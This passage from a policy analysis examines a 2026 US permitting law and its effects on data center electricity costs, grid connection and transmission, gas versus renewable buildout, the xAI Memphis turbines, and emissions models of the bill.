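If a data center pays for a $120 million upgrade in cash, a regulated utility normally cannot earn a profit on that money. If the utility pays and recovers the cost over 40 years, it does earn a profit, and other customers bear the risk that the data center leaves. Utilities therefore have a reason to prefer funding the upgrade themselves, even when the data center is willing to pay. Pomerantz (2026), in *Keep Data Centers On The Grid*, expects investor-owned utilities to be at least as opposed as data center developers to reforms that threaten the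 utilities' profits.

The Data Center Coalition, the industry's leading trade group, objects to rules that cover only data centers. When a House committee narrowed its ratepayer bill in July, the coalition said the change left ordinary Americans exposed to the costs of growth in other industries, Broadband Breakfast reported. The coalition has an interest in sharing the costs, but it has a point. Kolus and colleagues attribute 61 to 70 percent of the growth in electricity demand through 2035 to data centers, while the comparison cited earlier puts their share at only a third through 2030. By either estimate, other users cause a substantial part of the growth, and the federal charge does not apply to them.

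Many AI companies may find the charge worth paying for faster construction. *How BAAJA Would Benefit AI Data Centers, According to the AI Industry* (Brown, 2026) collects statements to that effect from the industry and its allies. Brown wrote it for the Revolving Door Project, which opposes corporate influence on government. The statements show that the industry expected to gain from the law, but households could gain too if the power supply grows enough.

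### Will data centers leave the grid?

A data center that generates all its own power avoids the charge. Kircher and Cha warn that the Act could push developers to do this with inefficient gas turbines, and that nothing in it would stop them.

Some companies already plan to build data centers off the grid. Pomerantz cites reports that Amazon is developing a 7.6-gigawatt one in West Texas and that Microsoft is working with Chevron on another of about 2 gigawatts nearby, both running on gas. But the reports predate the bill, and FERC does not set transmission rates in most of Texas. Pomerantz instead attributes the plans to how slowly utilities connect new customers. A company that has ordered billions of dollars' worth of chips loses a great deal by waiting several years for a connection.

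The charge is small by comparison. For the hypothetical 300-megawatt data center running at full power, the extra $14 million a year comes to about half a cent per kilowatt-hour. That alone is unlikely to justify building a private power plant, though it might persuade a developer who was already close to building one.

Data centers are more likely to avoid some of the charges than all of them. A data center could stay connected but reduce its share of the costs by running its own generators in the busiest hours. FERC could limit this by basing the charge on the capacity a data center reserves, because the utility has to build for that amount whether or not the data center uses it.

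If a data center supplies all its own power, the effect on other customers' bills depends on where it is. In a region with spare power plants and lines, other customers lose the data center's help in paying for them. In PJM, they may save money because the data center stays out of the capacity auction. The data center still competes with utilities for gas and turbines, which could raise costs for everyone.

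Pomerantz proposes giving data centers faster grid access if they operate and pay in ways that benefit all ratepayers. The Act requires part of that payment, but a data center's wait still depends largely on how quickly utilities can build lines and find enough power.

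## Will faster permits bring more power, and how soon?

Faster permits could bring some extra power by 2028, mainly from wind and solar projects that need little more than federal approval. The largest gains depend on new long-distance lines, which are unlikely to open before the early 2030s. In the Berkeley forecast, data centers more than triple their power use between 2024 and 2030, and much of that new demand would come before those lines open.

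Supporters of the Act often described federal permits as the main obstacle to building in America, which is roughly true of long power lines, geothermal plants and, under Trump, wind farms. Most gas plants, solar farms and batteries wait longer for other things.

### How long reviews take

Roughly 100,000 federal actions a year go through NEPA, according to *Unlocking US federal permitting*, a study by the consulting firm McKinsey. CEQ, the White House environmental office, has estimated that about 95 percent of them fall under categorical exclusions and fewer than 1 percent need an environmental impact statement. Many of the largest projects need one.

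CEQ also studied 1,276 impact statements that agencies finished between 2010 and 2018. The statements took a median of 3.5 years, but a few very slow reviews pulled the average up to 4.5 years. The sample included highways and forest plans as well as power projects.

For energy projects alone, King and colleagues report median review times of 34 months for power lines and 15 months for pipelines. The data come from the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group that analyzed 53 power lines and 35 pipelines whose reviews began in 2010 or later. Both samples are small and leave out projects whose start or end dates the group could not find, which may include some of the messiest reviews. American Clean Power, the renewable energy trade group, gives much longer averages of 4.5 years for clean energy and 6.5 years for transmission, but doesn't say which projects it counted.

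Records of how long the shorter reviews take are much worse. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Forest Service had averaged about 19 months for an environmental assessment in 2012 and about six months for a categorical exclusion. These figures suggest that even a short review can take months, but they are old and come from one agency, so they can't show how long a solar farm waits today.

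Few wind and solar projects need the longest kind of review. David Adelman, a law professor at the University of Texas, looked at projects from 2010 to 2021 and found that fewer than 5 percent needed a comprehensive federal review or a permit of their own. Most of the projects were on private land. But McKinsey points out that some developers choose private land to avoid a federal review, so the share is low partly because reviews are burdensome. There is no equally good count for all energy projects.

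### How often opponents sue, and how often they win

McKinsey reports that about 30 percent of projects with an impact statement face a lawsuit, and that nearly 90 percent of the plaintiffs claim a NEPA violation. These figures closely match those in a Stanford study of 355 energy and transport projects that completed their statements between 2010 and 2018. Solar projects had the highest lawsuit rate in that study, at 64 percent, but this rate does not apply to solar in general because the solar farms that need an impact statement are mostly large ones on federal land.

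A district court lawsuit typically delays a project by one to two years. About a third of NEPA cases go to an appeals court, and those take 4.2 years on average to resolve. Federal agencies won 80 percent of the appeals decided between 2013 and 2022.

Together, these numbers mean that out of 100 projects with impact statements, about 30 get sued, about 10 of the cases reach an appeals court, and the agency loses about two of those. This calculation is rough because it combines percentages from different samples and leaves out district court losses that nobody appealed. McKinsey describes the four years as an average project delay, which is probably too high, because developers can often keep building during a case unless a judge halts the work or a lender holds back money.

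The threat of a lawsuit can slow a project even if nobody sues. *The Costs of Federal Permitting* (Bagley, 2026), a review of the evidence for an economics conference, concludes that most of the cost of federal permitting comes from precautions against losing in court. Agencies write longer studies than the law requires, and developers avoid projects likely to attract a lawsuit. If this is right, the Act's limits on lawsuits could eventually shorten reviews more than its deadlines do. Officials would first have to trust that shorter studies will hold up in court, which could take several years of court decisions.

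Bagley finds strong support for the claim that permitting substantially hinders construction, but says the available studies cannot reliably measure the effect. Projects differ in too many ways, and no dataset includes projects that developers never proposed.

### What else holds projects up

*We can't decarbonize if we can't build* (Hausfather, 2026) reports that more than 2,000 gigawatts of power plants and batteries are waiting to connect to the grid. That exceeds the combined capacity of all the plants now running in the country. Projects that opened in 2025 had typically spent 61 months in line, compared with 36 months for those that opened in 2015. The wait is longer than the median time to complete an environmental impact statement, and it also applies to plants on private land that need no federal review.

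Many of the waiting projects are speculative, because developers reserve places for more plants than they expect to build. PJM recently cleared out such requests. *What energy infrastructure are people trying to build?* (Kircher, 2026) reports that PJM's new queue has 200 gigawatts: 100 of gas, 60 of batteries, 19 of solar, 17 of nuclear and 4 of wind. That is still enough to double the region's capacity.

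Power plants approved to connect to the grid may still not get built. More than 50 gigawatts of solar, wind and batteries can now connect to PJM's grid, but it is unclear how much of that developers will build, according to Canary Media's *PJM has finally greenlit a lot of new clean power*.

Developers also face long waits for equipment. GE Vernova, a leading maker of gas turbines, expected to end 2025 with orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts, and it planned to make about 20 gigawatts a year. That is four years of production, so a developer that has not reserved a turbine may wait until around 2030 even if it has every permit. Data centers and power plants of every kind also need transformers. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks in mid-2025, or about two and a half years.

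In November 2026 the International Energy Agency listed delayed grid connections and shortages of power equipment, chip packaging and memory among the limits on data center growth, Asianet Newsable reported. The agency also said planned projects in Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what the local grids can now support. The Act may help with grid connections but does nothing to increase the supply of chips.

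Local governments can block a power plant even if it needs no federal approval. By 2025, Columbia University's Sabin Center had counted 459 counties and municipalities in 44 states with severe restrictions on renewable energy projects. Local opposition can also block the data centers that would buy the power, as the local votes against them in November 2026 show.

Wind and solar projects have also become harder to finance. The 2025 tax law ended their main federal tax credits for projects that had not begun construction by July 4, 2026, unless they open by the end of 2027. The Act came five months after the first deadline. Evolved Energy Research, an energy modeling firm, estimated that the tax law would reduce new capacity between 2025 and 2030 by about 29 gigawatts of solar and 43 gigawatts of wind, on top of the effects of the administration's own policies. Developers who started in time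 generally have about four years to finish, which makes a prompt permit very valuable to them.

The Act does not change the tariffs that raise the price of steel, transformers and batteries. In its modeling, NRDC assumes that these tariffs will last until 2040 because American manufacturers will fight to keep them.

### Which projects are waiting for federal permits?

The main obstacles differ a great deal by technology:

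| Project | What usually takes longest | Importance of federal permits |
|---|---|---|
| Gas plant | Turbines and grid connection | Low for the plant, high for an interstate pipeline that supplies it |
| Solar farm | Grid connection and local zoning | Low on most private land, high on federal land |
| Onshore wind farm | Pentagon clearance, then power lines and zoning | High since 2025 |
| Offshore wind farm | Federal approvals, then cost | Very high |
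| Batteries | Grid connection and local approval | Low |
| Nuclear reactor | Financing and construction | Always needs a license, but construction usually takes longer |
| Geothermal plant | Leases, permits and test drilling | High on federal land |
| Long power line | Routes, planning and payment | High, along with state approval |

Wind power is the clearest case of federal delay, though slow environmental studies are not the main cause. Officials could clear many of the wind projects held up at the Pentagon in a few hours. The Act's rules against unequal treatment matter more to wind developers than its changes to NEPA.

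Geothermal developers have the best case for changing NEPA itself. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory, since renamed the National Laboratory of the Rockies, found that a geothermal project on federal land could face up to six reviews. Combining or removing some of them would save time at stages when a company has spent a lot on drilling and earned nothing.

The last big American nuclear project suggests that a faster license would help only a little. Georgia Power and its partners received a license for two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in 2012 and opened the second in 2024, years late and far over budget. Smaller reactors may be faster to build, but no company has yet shown this on a commercial scale in the United States.

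Transmission is the most important case because it affects the others. St. John reports that supporters and opponents of the bill agreed that the lack of high-voltage lines is the main barrier to solar, wind and storage. Hausfather notes that companies built only 411 miles of new high-capacity lines in 2025, less than they built a decade ago. Analysts think deep cuts in emissions would require about 5,000 miles a year.

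King and colleagues report that an interstate line takes ten years on average, if it is built at all. The median impact statement accounts for 34 months of that. Even if federal agencies finished their studies immediately, developers would still need years for state approvals, land, contracts and construction. The Act's rules on routes, planning and payment will therefore probably matter more for transmission than its changes to NEPA.

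### What earlier reforms achieved

Congress has tried to speed up permits several times, with mixed results. The 2005 energy law shortened some reviews and created the backstop siting power that FERC has never managed to use. A 2015 law, FAST-41, set up a federal council to coordinate large projects, with public timetables and a two-year deadline for filing lawsuits. McKinsey reports that projects in that program get decisions nearly 18 months faster than others. But developers choose whether to join, and those with well-prepared applications may be more likely to, so the program probably explains only part of the difference.

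The 2023 amendments to NEPA are the closest precedent for the Act. McKinsey credits them with reducing the share of impact statements that took more than two years, from 71 percent before the amendments to 61 percent in 2023 and 2024. The dates don't support this very well, because any statement that took more than two years and was finished by December 2024 must have been started before the amendments passed in June 2023. The new deadlines may have sped up some of that work, but a fair test needs statements that were started under them. The median completion time had also been falling for several years.

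Experience abroad is somewhat encouraging. King and colleagues note that after Germany simplified its approval process, its federal grid regulator approved 45 percent more kilometers of high-voltage lines in 2025 than in 2024. But it will take years to see how many of those lines get built.

Pennsylvania improved its state permitting mostly through better management. Its environmental agency had a backlog of 1,750 applications and cleared 73 percent of it within two weeks of starting. Two new offices helped by moving staff to wherever work was piling up. McKinsey lists a lack of staff and training among the common causes of slow NEPA reviews. A legal deadline does not provide either, so an agency with too few biologists may miss it.

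### Where does the $1.5 trillion come from?

Trump administration officials said the Act could unlock $1.5 trillion in new energy investment, according to ABC News' *Trump will sign a bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* (2026). Portuondo reports that the claim also appears in a White House release.

The number probably comes from McKinsey, which measured something quite different. The firm estimated that $240 billion to $280 billion of infrastructure spending enters federal permitting each year and that the average dollar stays there for four to five years. It concluded that $1.1 trillion to $1.5 trillion was in the process at any one time.

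Business groups then presented the top of that range as what reform would deliver. Business Roundtable's *Bipartisan Permitting Reform Would Help America Build Faster* says an overhaul would "unlock $1.5 trillion in potential investment", along with up to $2.4 trillion in economic growth and enough power for 38 million to 54 million homes. The growth and homes figures match McKinsey's. *America needs real permitting reform*, from the gas pipeline company Williams, uses all three figures.

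The White House version has several problems. McKinsey counted spending in eight sectors, including manufacturing, mining and transport, so much of the money is not for energy. Companies also already plan to spend most of it, and many of their projects will get permits under any rules.

The figure also depends on the length of the wait, because it is the amount that enters permitting each year multiplied by the years it stays there. At the high end, $280 billion times five years is $1.4 trillion, or about $1.5 trillion allowing for rounding. Agencies would have to approve every project immediately to release all of it.

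If permitting took one year less, about $240 billion to $280 billion of projects across the eight sectors would get their permits early. This would be a one-time effect. Afterward, the value of projects permitted each year would be the same as before, unless faster permits also led companies to propose more projects. McKinsey itself estimates that a one-year cut would produce at least $22 billion in returns on investment.

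The four-to-five-year wait is McKinsey's average weighted by project cost, although Epifani (2025), writing for ClearPath, gives it as the average for projects. With that weighting, one $5 billion mine counts as much as a hundred $50 million projects, and the typical project has a shorter wait.

The White House Council of Economic Advisers made a more careful estimate, that the bill would eventually add $82 billion to $164 billion a year to the economy, or about a quarter to half a percent. EconoTimes' *CEA Projects Long-Run U.S. Output Gains of Up to $164 Billion* points out that this assumes impact statements will take two years on average, which existing law has required since 2023. The estimate therefore counts agencies' compliance with an existing deadline as a benefit of the Act. The Act may well help, but much of the gain depends on how agencies behave.

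### How much capacity the models add

Independent forecasts are better evidence than the White House claim, although most analyzed the September bill and covered only some of its provisions. Resources for the Future used a model from the National Laboratory of the Rockies that divides the country into 90 regions and calculates which plants and lines to build in each. In the central case, total transmission capacity is 30 percent higher in 2041 than without the bill, and capacity between regions more than doubles. Most of the growth between regions comes after 2032.

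The same study projects a surprisingly large early effect, with about 60 gigawatts more clean energy capacity in 2028 than without the bill, according to Geman (2026), in *How the permitting bill could change the energy landscape*. If that were all wind and solar, running at 30 percent of capacity on average, it would produce about 158 terawatt-hours a year, or about a third of the growth that Berkeley expects in data center demand between 2024 and 2030.

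Sixty gigawatts by 2028 looks too optimistic. It is more than the roughly 49 gigawatts of capacity of all kinds that American developers added in 2024. If the 300 or so wind projects waiting for the Pentagon averaged 200 megawatts each, they would add up to 60 gigawatts, but the industry has never built more than about 17 gigawatts of wind in a year. Solar farms could supply part of the total, and some developers already have equipment and a grid connection, but the others would need to get both within two years.

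King and colleagues found that the bill's transmission provisions would add 17 to 249 gigawatts of clean capacity by 2040. The range is wide because the amount added depends on future prices of gas and renewable equipment. When gas is cheap and wind turbines are expensive, a new power line gives developers much less reason to build a wind farm. In all their cases, companies build lines between regions nearly three times as fast as in the past decade or more.

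The Solar Energy Industries Association circulated a higher estimate in Congress. It projected that wind and solar would produce over 37 percent of the country's power in 2035 under the bill, compared with about 20 percent under "obstructed permitting", Geman reports. The comparison assumes the bill would end the obstruction completely, which is not guaranteed.

More supply should lower prices, but not everywhere or in every year. Kolus and colleagues expect household electricity prices to be 3 to 4 percent lower in 2035 than they would be without the Act, with reductions in at least 46 states. In their middle scenario, easier pipeline construction allows more gas exports, which temporarily raises gas prices in the 2030s and makes power more expensive in some states.

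NRDC tested a pessimistic case in which the administration keeps blocking permits and developers build only the wind and solar projects already under construction or likely to go ahead through 2028. Most of the early gains disappear in that case. *What the permitting reform bill could do for renewable energy* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that NRDC expects officials to find other ways to limit clean energy.

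### When the power could arrive

Construction times and equipment orders suggest roughly this order:

| Period | What the Act could add | What could delay it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Almost no new power. Agencies rewrite their procedures, and the Pentagon could clear dozens of wind farms | Officials who still refuse to sign. Developers cannot file the new lawsuits until about June at the earliest |
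| 2028 | The first of those wind farms, some delayed solar farms, and more capacity on existing lines | Transformers and grid connections |
| 2029–2031 | Gas plants with turbines on order, new pipelines, more solar farms and batteries, and some geothermal plants | Turbine supply, the loss of tax credits and local opposition |
| 2032–2035 | The first major lines between regions that the new rules made possible | Disputes over routes and payment |
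| After 2035 | A much larger network, and perhaps more nuclear reactors | High construction costs |

It is uncertain when new lines will open. NRDC assumes that the first new lines between regions could open in 2032 under the Act, compared with 2038 if planners had only FERC's Order 1920. But FERC still has to write the rules, and planners have to choose the lines before any developer can apply for a route. Lines usually take ten years, so one started in 2027 would open in 2037. A line that opens by 2032 would probably have to be one that a developer has already spent years preparing. For existing lines, NRDC assumes that better equipment will add 10 percent to capacity by 2032, with steady gains from 2026.

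Upgrades to existing lines are more likely than new lines to help data centers before 2030. A utility can install sensors or replace wires within a few years, often without new land. Data centers could also use less power during the few hours when the grid is most heavily loaded, which would let utilities connect some of them before new plants and lines are ready.

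## Does the Act favor gas-fired power for data centers?

No rule in the Act favors gas over other power sources. The Act does little for gas plants, because few need the federal reviews it shortens. Most models of the bill predict slightly lower greenhouse gas emissions. But the Act clearly helps the pipelines that supply gas plants, and it makes pipeline permits hard for a later president to undo. It also became law while many data center developers were ordering gas turbines to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

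### The case against the Act

The opponents included the Environmental Integrity Project, the Center for Biological Diversity, the Sierra Club, the League of Conservation Voters and a campaign called No Dirty Data Center Deal. Their argument, which depends heavily on timing, is that the Act speeds up whatever federal agencies are willing to approve, and Trump's agencies are willing to approve gas. Data center companies will pay a great deal for early power, and gas developers have projects ready. Opponents say wind and solar developers may eventually get their permits, but by then new pipelines and gas plants will be running with permits that the next president will struggle to revoke.

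Jen Duggan of the Environmental Integrity Project called the bill "a gift to some of the biggest polluters in America", ABC News reported. She and other critics expect added pollution from fossil fuels to outweigh the gains for renewable energy. Friends of the Earth's *Resources Opposing Senate Permitting Reform Bill BAAJA* (2026) says the bill would "lock in a new generation of fossil infrastructure", probably to serve gas plants for AI data centers. Geman reports that the League of Conservation Voters and similar groups fear the administration will keep obstructing renewable projects whatever the law requires.

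Some opponents of the Act have spent years trying to get renewable projects built. The lawyer Matt Pawa represented a citizens' group that wanted permits for Cape Wind, a proposed offshore wind farm in Massachusetts. He warned in 2010 that environmental lawyers' delaying tactics had become a threat to clean energy. Pawa (2026) still argues in *Stop BAAJA now!* that the Act will lock in decades of fossil fuel infrastructure.

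### Which provisions help gas?

Four parts of the Act matter most to gas companies. They affect gas plants, pipelines and export terminals for liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled to a liquid so that ships can carry it, in different ways:

| Provision | Gas plant for a data center | Interstate pipeline | LNG terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on NEPA lawsuits | Helps only if the plant needs a federal approval | Helps | Helps |
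| Exclusion for upgrades to existing pipelines | Helps through the fuel supply | Helps | Helps through the fuel supply |
| Longer general permits for filling wetlands | Helps if the plant fills very little | Helps | Rarely helps, because terminals usually fill too much |
| Protection of issued permits | Protects federal permits | Helps | Helps |

The Act's limits on lawsuits matter most for LNG terminals and long pipelines, which need FERC's approval and usually a full environmental study. In August 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington canceled FERC's approval of two planned terminals in South Texas, Rio Grande LNG and Texas LNG, over flaws in their environmental studies. In March 2025 the court reconsidered and let the approvals stand while FERC corrected the flaws. The Act rules out such cancellations, so had it been in force, the companies would have avoided those seven months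 of uncertainty.

The exclusion for pipeline upgrades may help data centers more. A company can often move more gas through an existing pipeline by adding compressors, which raise the pressure, or it can lay a second pipe beside the first. The exclusion's effect will depend largely on whether agencies count that second pipe as an upgrade or as a new pipeline, which still needs a study.

Opponents also expect the Act to increase gas exports. Climate advocates told Kusnetz (2026), in *How the Bipartisan Permitting Bill Could Drive Up Natural Gas Exports*, that it would speed up pipelines and lock in future LNG projects. The Congressional Research Service outline of the September bill lists parts on power lines, geothermal, hydropower and offshore energy, but none on gas exports. A 2024 permitting bill by Senators Joe Manchin and John Barrasso included a part on gas exports that gave the Energy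 Department 90 days to decide on export applications. LNG companies gain from the 2026 law mainly through its general rules.

The most important of those rules for LNG is probably the permit protection. An exporter needs FERC's approval for the terminal and the Energy Department's authorization to sell the gas abroad. The department has long held that it can change an authorization later if exports turn out to harm the public. Public Citizen's *Senate Permitting Legislation—S. 5653, or BAAJA—Undermines Regulation of Existing LNG Exports* argues that the bill weakens this power and exposes consumers to higher prices. That reading is plausible because a terminal cannot export without the authorization. But agencies may still act against a permit under "any applicable law". The department would presumably cite the Natural Gas Act, and a court will have to decide whether that is enough.

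INGAA (2026), which represents the owners of interstate gas pipelines, called the bill a "historic breakthrough". Gas plants have less to gain, because many of them need no NEPA review. Oil Change International's *The proposed U.S. infrastructure permitting reform bill would be a disaster* (2026) predicts "a massive expansion of gas infrastructure to power AI data centers". That prediction describes the Act's own effect on pipelines much better than its effect on plants.

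### The climate case for the Act

Supporters point out that most of the projects waiting to connect to the grid are clean. King and colleagues report that renewable energy and storage made up 85 percent of the capacity in line at the end of 2025. These projects also depend more on power lines than gas plants do. A developer can build a gas plant near a data center and bring in the fuel by pipeline, but a wind farm has to be built where there is enough wind.

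The Act also gives major power lines something close to the federal approval that interstate pipelines already had. Whitehouse and Heinrich could fairly argue that this changes more for wind and solar than for gas. The permit protections also currently help wind developers, whose permits the administration has attacked, more than gas developers, whose permits it supports.

The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University offers some evidence that clean developers would use the opportunity. It found that under the 2025 tax law, the power sector would still achieve 74 percent of the new clean capacity and 67 percent of the emissions reductions expected from 2025 to 2035 under President Biden's climate law. The center recommends permitting reform to allow more clean supply, along with measures to manage emissions from gas.

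Peter Erickson, a researcher who has spent years arguing for limits on fossil fuel supply, came to support the bill's side of the argument. In *Letter to Bill McKibben re*, Erickson (2026) told McKibben, a climate activist, that the case for blocking fossil fuel projects was coherent but had limits. He asked McKibben what a better law would contain and why it would be worth the wait.

The 85 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it includes many requests from before the rush to build data centers. Gas makes up half of the capacity in PJM's new queue, while wind, solar and batteries together make up about 40 percent. A gigawatt of gas can produce two or three times as much electricity in a year as a gigawatt of solar. Faster connections would now help a lot of gas-fired capacity, at least in PJM, the region with the most data centers.

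### How much gas power is planned for data centers?

In January 2026 Global Energy Monitor, a research group that tracks power plants, counted about 252 gigawatts of gas plants in development in the United States. Developers intended more than a third of that capacity to supply data centers directly. A month later the data firm Cleanview identified 46 planned data centers, with a combined demand of 56 gigawatts, that would generate their own power on site, mostly from gas. Many of these projects will never open, if only because manufacturers cannot build turbines fast enough.

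Oil & Gas Watch's *Permitting 'reform' bill likely to accelerate construction of pipelines, LNG terminals* counts at least 95 gas plants planned for data centers and at least 36 planned gas pipelines. It cites Environmental Integrity Project research that the plants could release more greenhouse gas each year than Australia.

The comparison with Australia almost certainly describes the plants' maximum emissions. Australia emits roughly 440 million metric tons a year. Gas plants emit about 0.4 to 0.55 tons per megawatt-hour, depending on their efficiency, so they would have to generate about 800 to 1,100 terawatt-hours a year to match it. The Berkeley forecast for all US data centers in 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours. The 95 plants could reach Australia's total only if developers built all of them and ran them nearly all the time, with much of the power going to other customers.

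### Air pollution in Memphis

Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog and fine particles. They also emit some formaldehyde, which causes cancer. A large modern power plant normally has a catalyst that removes most of the nitrogen oxides, but the smaller turbines that a developer can rent and install within weeks often lack one.

The best-documented case is the Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, which Elon Musk's company xAI opened in 2024. The local utility could not supply enough power at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines. County officials treated them as temporary equipment that could run for almost a year without an air permit. In the spring of 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represented opponents of the site, counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs, with a combined capacity of about 420 megawatts. It estimated that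 they could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

In July 2025 the county health department approved 15 turbines with a total capacity of 247 megawatts and limited them to 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Per megawatt, that limit is about a tenth of the law center's estimate for the earlier turbines. xAI could therefore have avoided most of the pollution with equipment installed from the start.

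The turbines' effect on the air people breathed is harder to determine. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found from satellite data that peak nitrogen dioxide levels near the site rose 79 percent after the data center opened. But peaks vary with the weather, and the area also has a refinery, a steel mill and another gas plant. The city paid for air tests that found no dangerous levels, but they did not measure ozone, the main ingredient of smog.

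The Act would not have changed the review of the Memphis turbines, because NEPA does not cover Clean Air Act permits. It could help in such cases by getting data centers onto the grid sooner. xAI said it would remove some turbines once a new substation could supply the site.

### What the emissions models predict

Several groups have compared the country's emissions with and without the bill. NRDC collected the results:

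| Model | What it covers | Change because of the bill, in million metric tons a year |
|---|---|---|
| King and colleagues | Whole economy | 5 to 148 lower in 2040 |
| Resources for the Future | Power plants | 50 to 175 lower in 2040, about 110 in the central case |
| Greenline Insights and the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions | Power plants | 173 lower in 2035 |
| NRDC, low-emissions case | Power plants | 54 lower in 2038, 33 lower in 2050 |
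| NRDC, high-emissions case | Power plants | 30 higher in 2038, 165 higher in 2050 |

Four of the five rows show a modest reduction. The largest cut King and colleagues found is about 4 percent of national emissions in 2040. Their range is wide because they tested one case with expensive gas and cheap renewables, and another with cheap gas, expensive renewables, faster economic growth and more LNG terminals. The bill cuts emissions by up to 1.5 billion tons over the whole period.

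Resources for the Future predicts that emissions will fall by about 200 million tons a year in the near term and by a total of 1.8 billion tons through 2041. The early cut depends on about 60 gigawatts of extra clean power by 2028, which is probably unrealistic. Even if all of that capacity replaced coal, the most polluting fuel, it would avoid only about 160 million tons a year. The rest would have to come from other changes, such as better use of existing plants.

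NRDC's high-emissions case assumes that gas stays cheap, that data centers use more power and that the administration keeps blocking wind and solar through 2028. By the end of the period, gas costs $2.75 per million British thermal units, compared with $4.64 in the other cases. NRDC did not run the same assumptions without the bill, so some of the extra emissions would happen anyway. NRDC describes the case as an outer bound and says its assumptions "may not be fully attributable to BAAJA".

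NRDC objects that other models credit the bill with the effects of FERC's Order 1920. In NRDC's low-emissions case, the bill cuts emissions by 54 million tons in 2038, and the order cuts them by another 39 million.

In *Potential impacts of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, Kircher (2026) modeled how the 2025 energy system would have differed if the bill had already been in full effect. He assigned ranges to the uncertain effects and calculated how likely each outcome was. With at least 75 percent probability, the bill increased domestic greenhouse gas emissions, deaths from fossil fuel pollution and fossil fuel exports. It also increased clean power in the model, but each extra kilowatt-hour came with 1.7 kilograms of added emissions from fossil fuels, compared with the roughly 1 kilogram that a coal plant emits per kilowatt-hour.

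Alex Trembath of the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favors faster building, objected that this model assumes higher oil and gas production. Kircher (2026) quotes and responds to this objection in *Addressing criticisms of my BAAJA modeling*. Trembath has a point, because the two sides disagree largely about how much, if at all, production would increase. But the more favorable models also make assumptions, such as that the new lines get built.

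Oil Change International and the Center for Biological Diversity use the supporters' own numbers to argue against the bill in *BAAJA Proponents’ Own Modeling Illuminates Bill’s Failures* (2026). In *BAAJA’s Epic Climate Fail*, Stockman (2026) calculates that US emissions in 2040 would be 2.1 billion tons above the level that climate goals require in the best case from King and colleagues, and 3.1 billion tons above it in the worst. The bill's largest effect, a cut of 148 million tons, would close about 7 percent of the smaller gap. Stockman is right that this is far too little, but the bill still reduces emissions slightly in the same modeling.

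### Gas that other countries burn

National emissions figures leave out emissions from American gas burned abroad, and counting them could change the result considerably. King and colleagues expect the bill to raise LNG exports by 8 to 15 percent, on top of an increase of 76 to 145 percent under current policy.

The United States exported about 15 billion cubic feet a day in 2025. If exports doubled without the Act, a further 8 to 15 percent would add 2.4 to 4.5 billion cubic feet a day. Burning that much gas releases roughly 50 to 90 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, which could cancel a large part of the domestic reduction. The net effect is smaller if the gas replaces other countries' gas, and emissions could fall if it replaces coal. The net effect is larger if the gas replaces wind and solar or leaks in transit, since methane, the main part of natural gas, warms the climate far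 more per ton than carbon dioxide.

### The 2024 bill

Analysts had a similar dispute over the Manchin-Barrasso bill. *Estimating the Climate Impacts of the Energy Permitting Reform Act of 2024* (Teplin, Mulvaney and Wang, 2024) estimated that the bill's power line rules and Order 1920 together would make the grid expand two to four times as fast, but did not study the rest of the bill. *Quantifying the Emissions Impacts of The Energy Permitting Reform Act of 2024* (Londagin, 2024) reviewed separate estimates for each part of the bill, including the parts that helped fossil fuels, and concluded that the bill would reduce emissions overall.

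Earthjustice answered that the 2024 bill was not a "slam dunk" for the climate and that nobody had measured its net effect on health. NRDC makes the same complaint about the 2026 models, which focus on emissions and energy prices. The 2024 results are only a rough guide to the Act because the earlier bill helped gas through a deadline for export decisions, while the Act does so through much broader limits on lawsuits and protections for permits.

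### How much gas would companies build without the Act?

Opponents blame the Act for new gas projects that supporters think companies would build anyway. While Trump is president, the supporters are probably mostly right. His administration ended a pause on new LNG export approvals on his first day in office. FERC sped up its environmental reviews in June 2025 and later repealed a rule that could delay construction of an approved pipeline during an appeal (Marcellus Drilling News, *The 1938 Law Running Your Pipeline Projects Was Never Updated*, 2026). In October 2026, FERC proposed making pipelines and LNG projects easier to approve (Howland, *FERC proposes easing regulatory pathway for gas pipeline, LNG projects*, 2026).

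In 2024, John Larsen of Rhodium Group told The Hill that a different administration might be able to do on its own much of what the Manchin-Barrasso bill offered fossil fuels.

But Marcellus Drilling News, which covers the Appalachian gas industry, also pointed out that Congress had not written any of these gains into law, so a later president or a new majority at FERC could reverse them. The Act makes some of them last, so its effect on gas will probably be small until January 2029 but could be much larger afterward if the next president wants to restrict gas.

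The clearest test of whether the Act favors gas will come when a later administration tries to revoke or tighten a gas permit and the owner sues. Pipeline projects will provide some evidence sooner. If pipeline companies rely heavily on the new exclusion for upgrades, and FERC approves many more projects than it did in 2025 and 2026, the Act is adding gas. If approvals continue at about the same rate, it is mostly protecting projects that would have gone ahead anyway.

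### Will wind and solar projects get their permits?

Most of the favorable forecasts assume that officials will stop holding up wind and solar projects, as they have done since 2025. If the delays continue, gas will benefit first from faster permits, and the Act will favor gas, as its opponents argued, in the years that matter most for data centers. Geman reports that Whitehouse and other Democrats have promised close oversight of the agencies. From January 2027, Democrats will have committee chairs who can call officials to testify.

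This question should be the easiest to settle. By the end of 2027 it will be clear whether the Pentagon has approved the wind farms waiting for its decision and whether the Interior Department has resumed routine decisions on solar. The Energy Information Administration's monthly list of planned power plants, which includes their construction status, will show whether developers are starting work on approved projects.

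Policies outside the Act will also affect the result. Energy Innovation's *The Economic Consumer Cost and Pollution Impacts of Federal Energy Policy Changes* modeled the effects of recent federal decisions through 2040, including limits on new wind and solar permits. Of these decisions, the Act addresses only the permit limits. The study found that the decisions would raise energy costs, worsen public health and reduce new capacity.

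### How long will the new gas plants run?

A gas plant can last 30 years or more, but its emissions depend on how many hours it runs. An efficient one-gigawatt plant that averages 80 percent of its capacity releases about 2.6 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. If it runs only when demand is high or the wind is weak, averaging 10 percent, it releases about 0.3 million tons.

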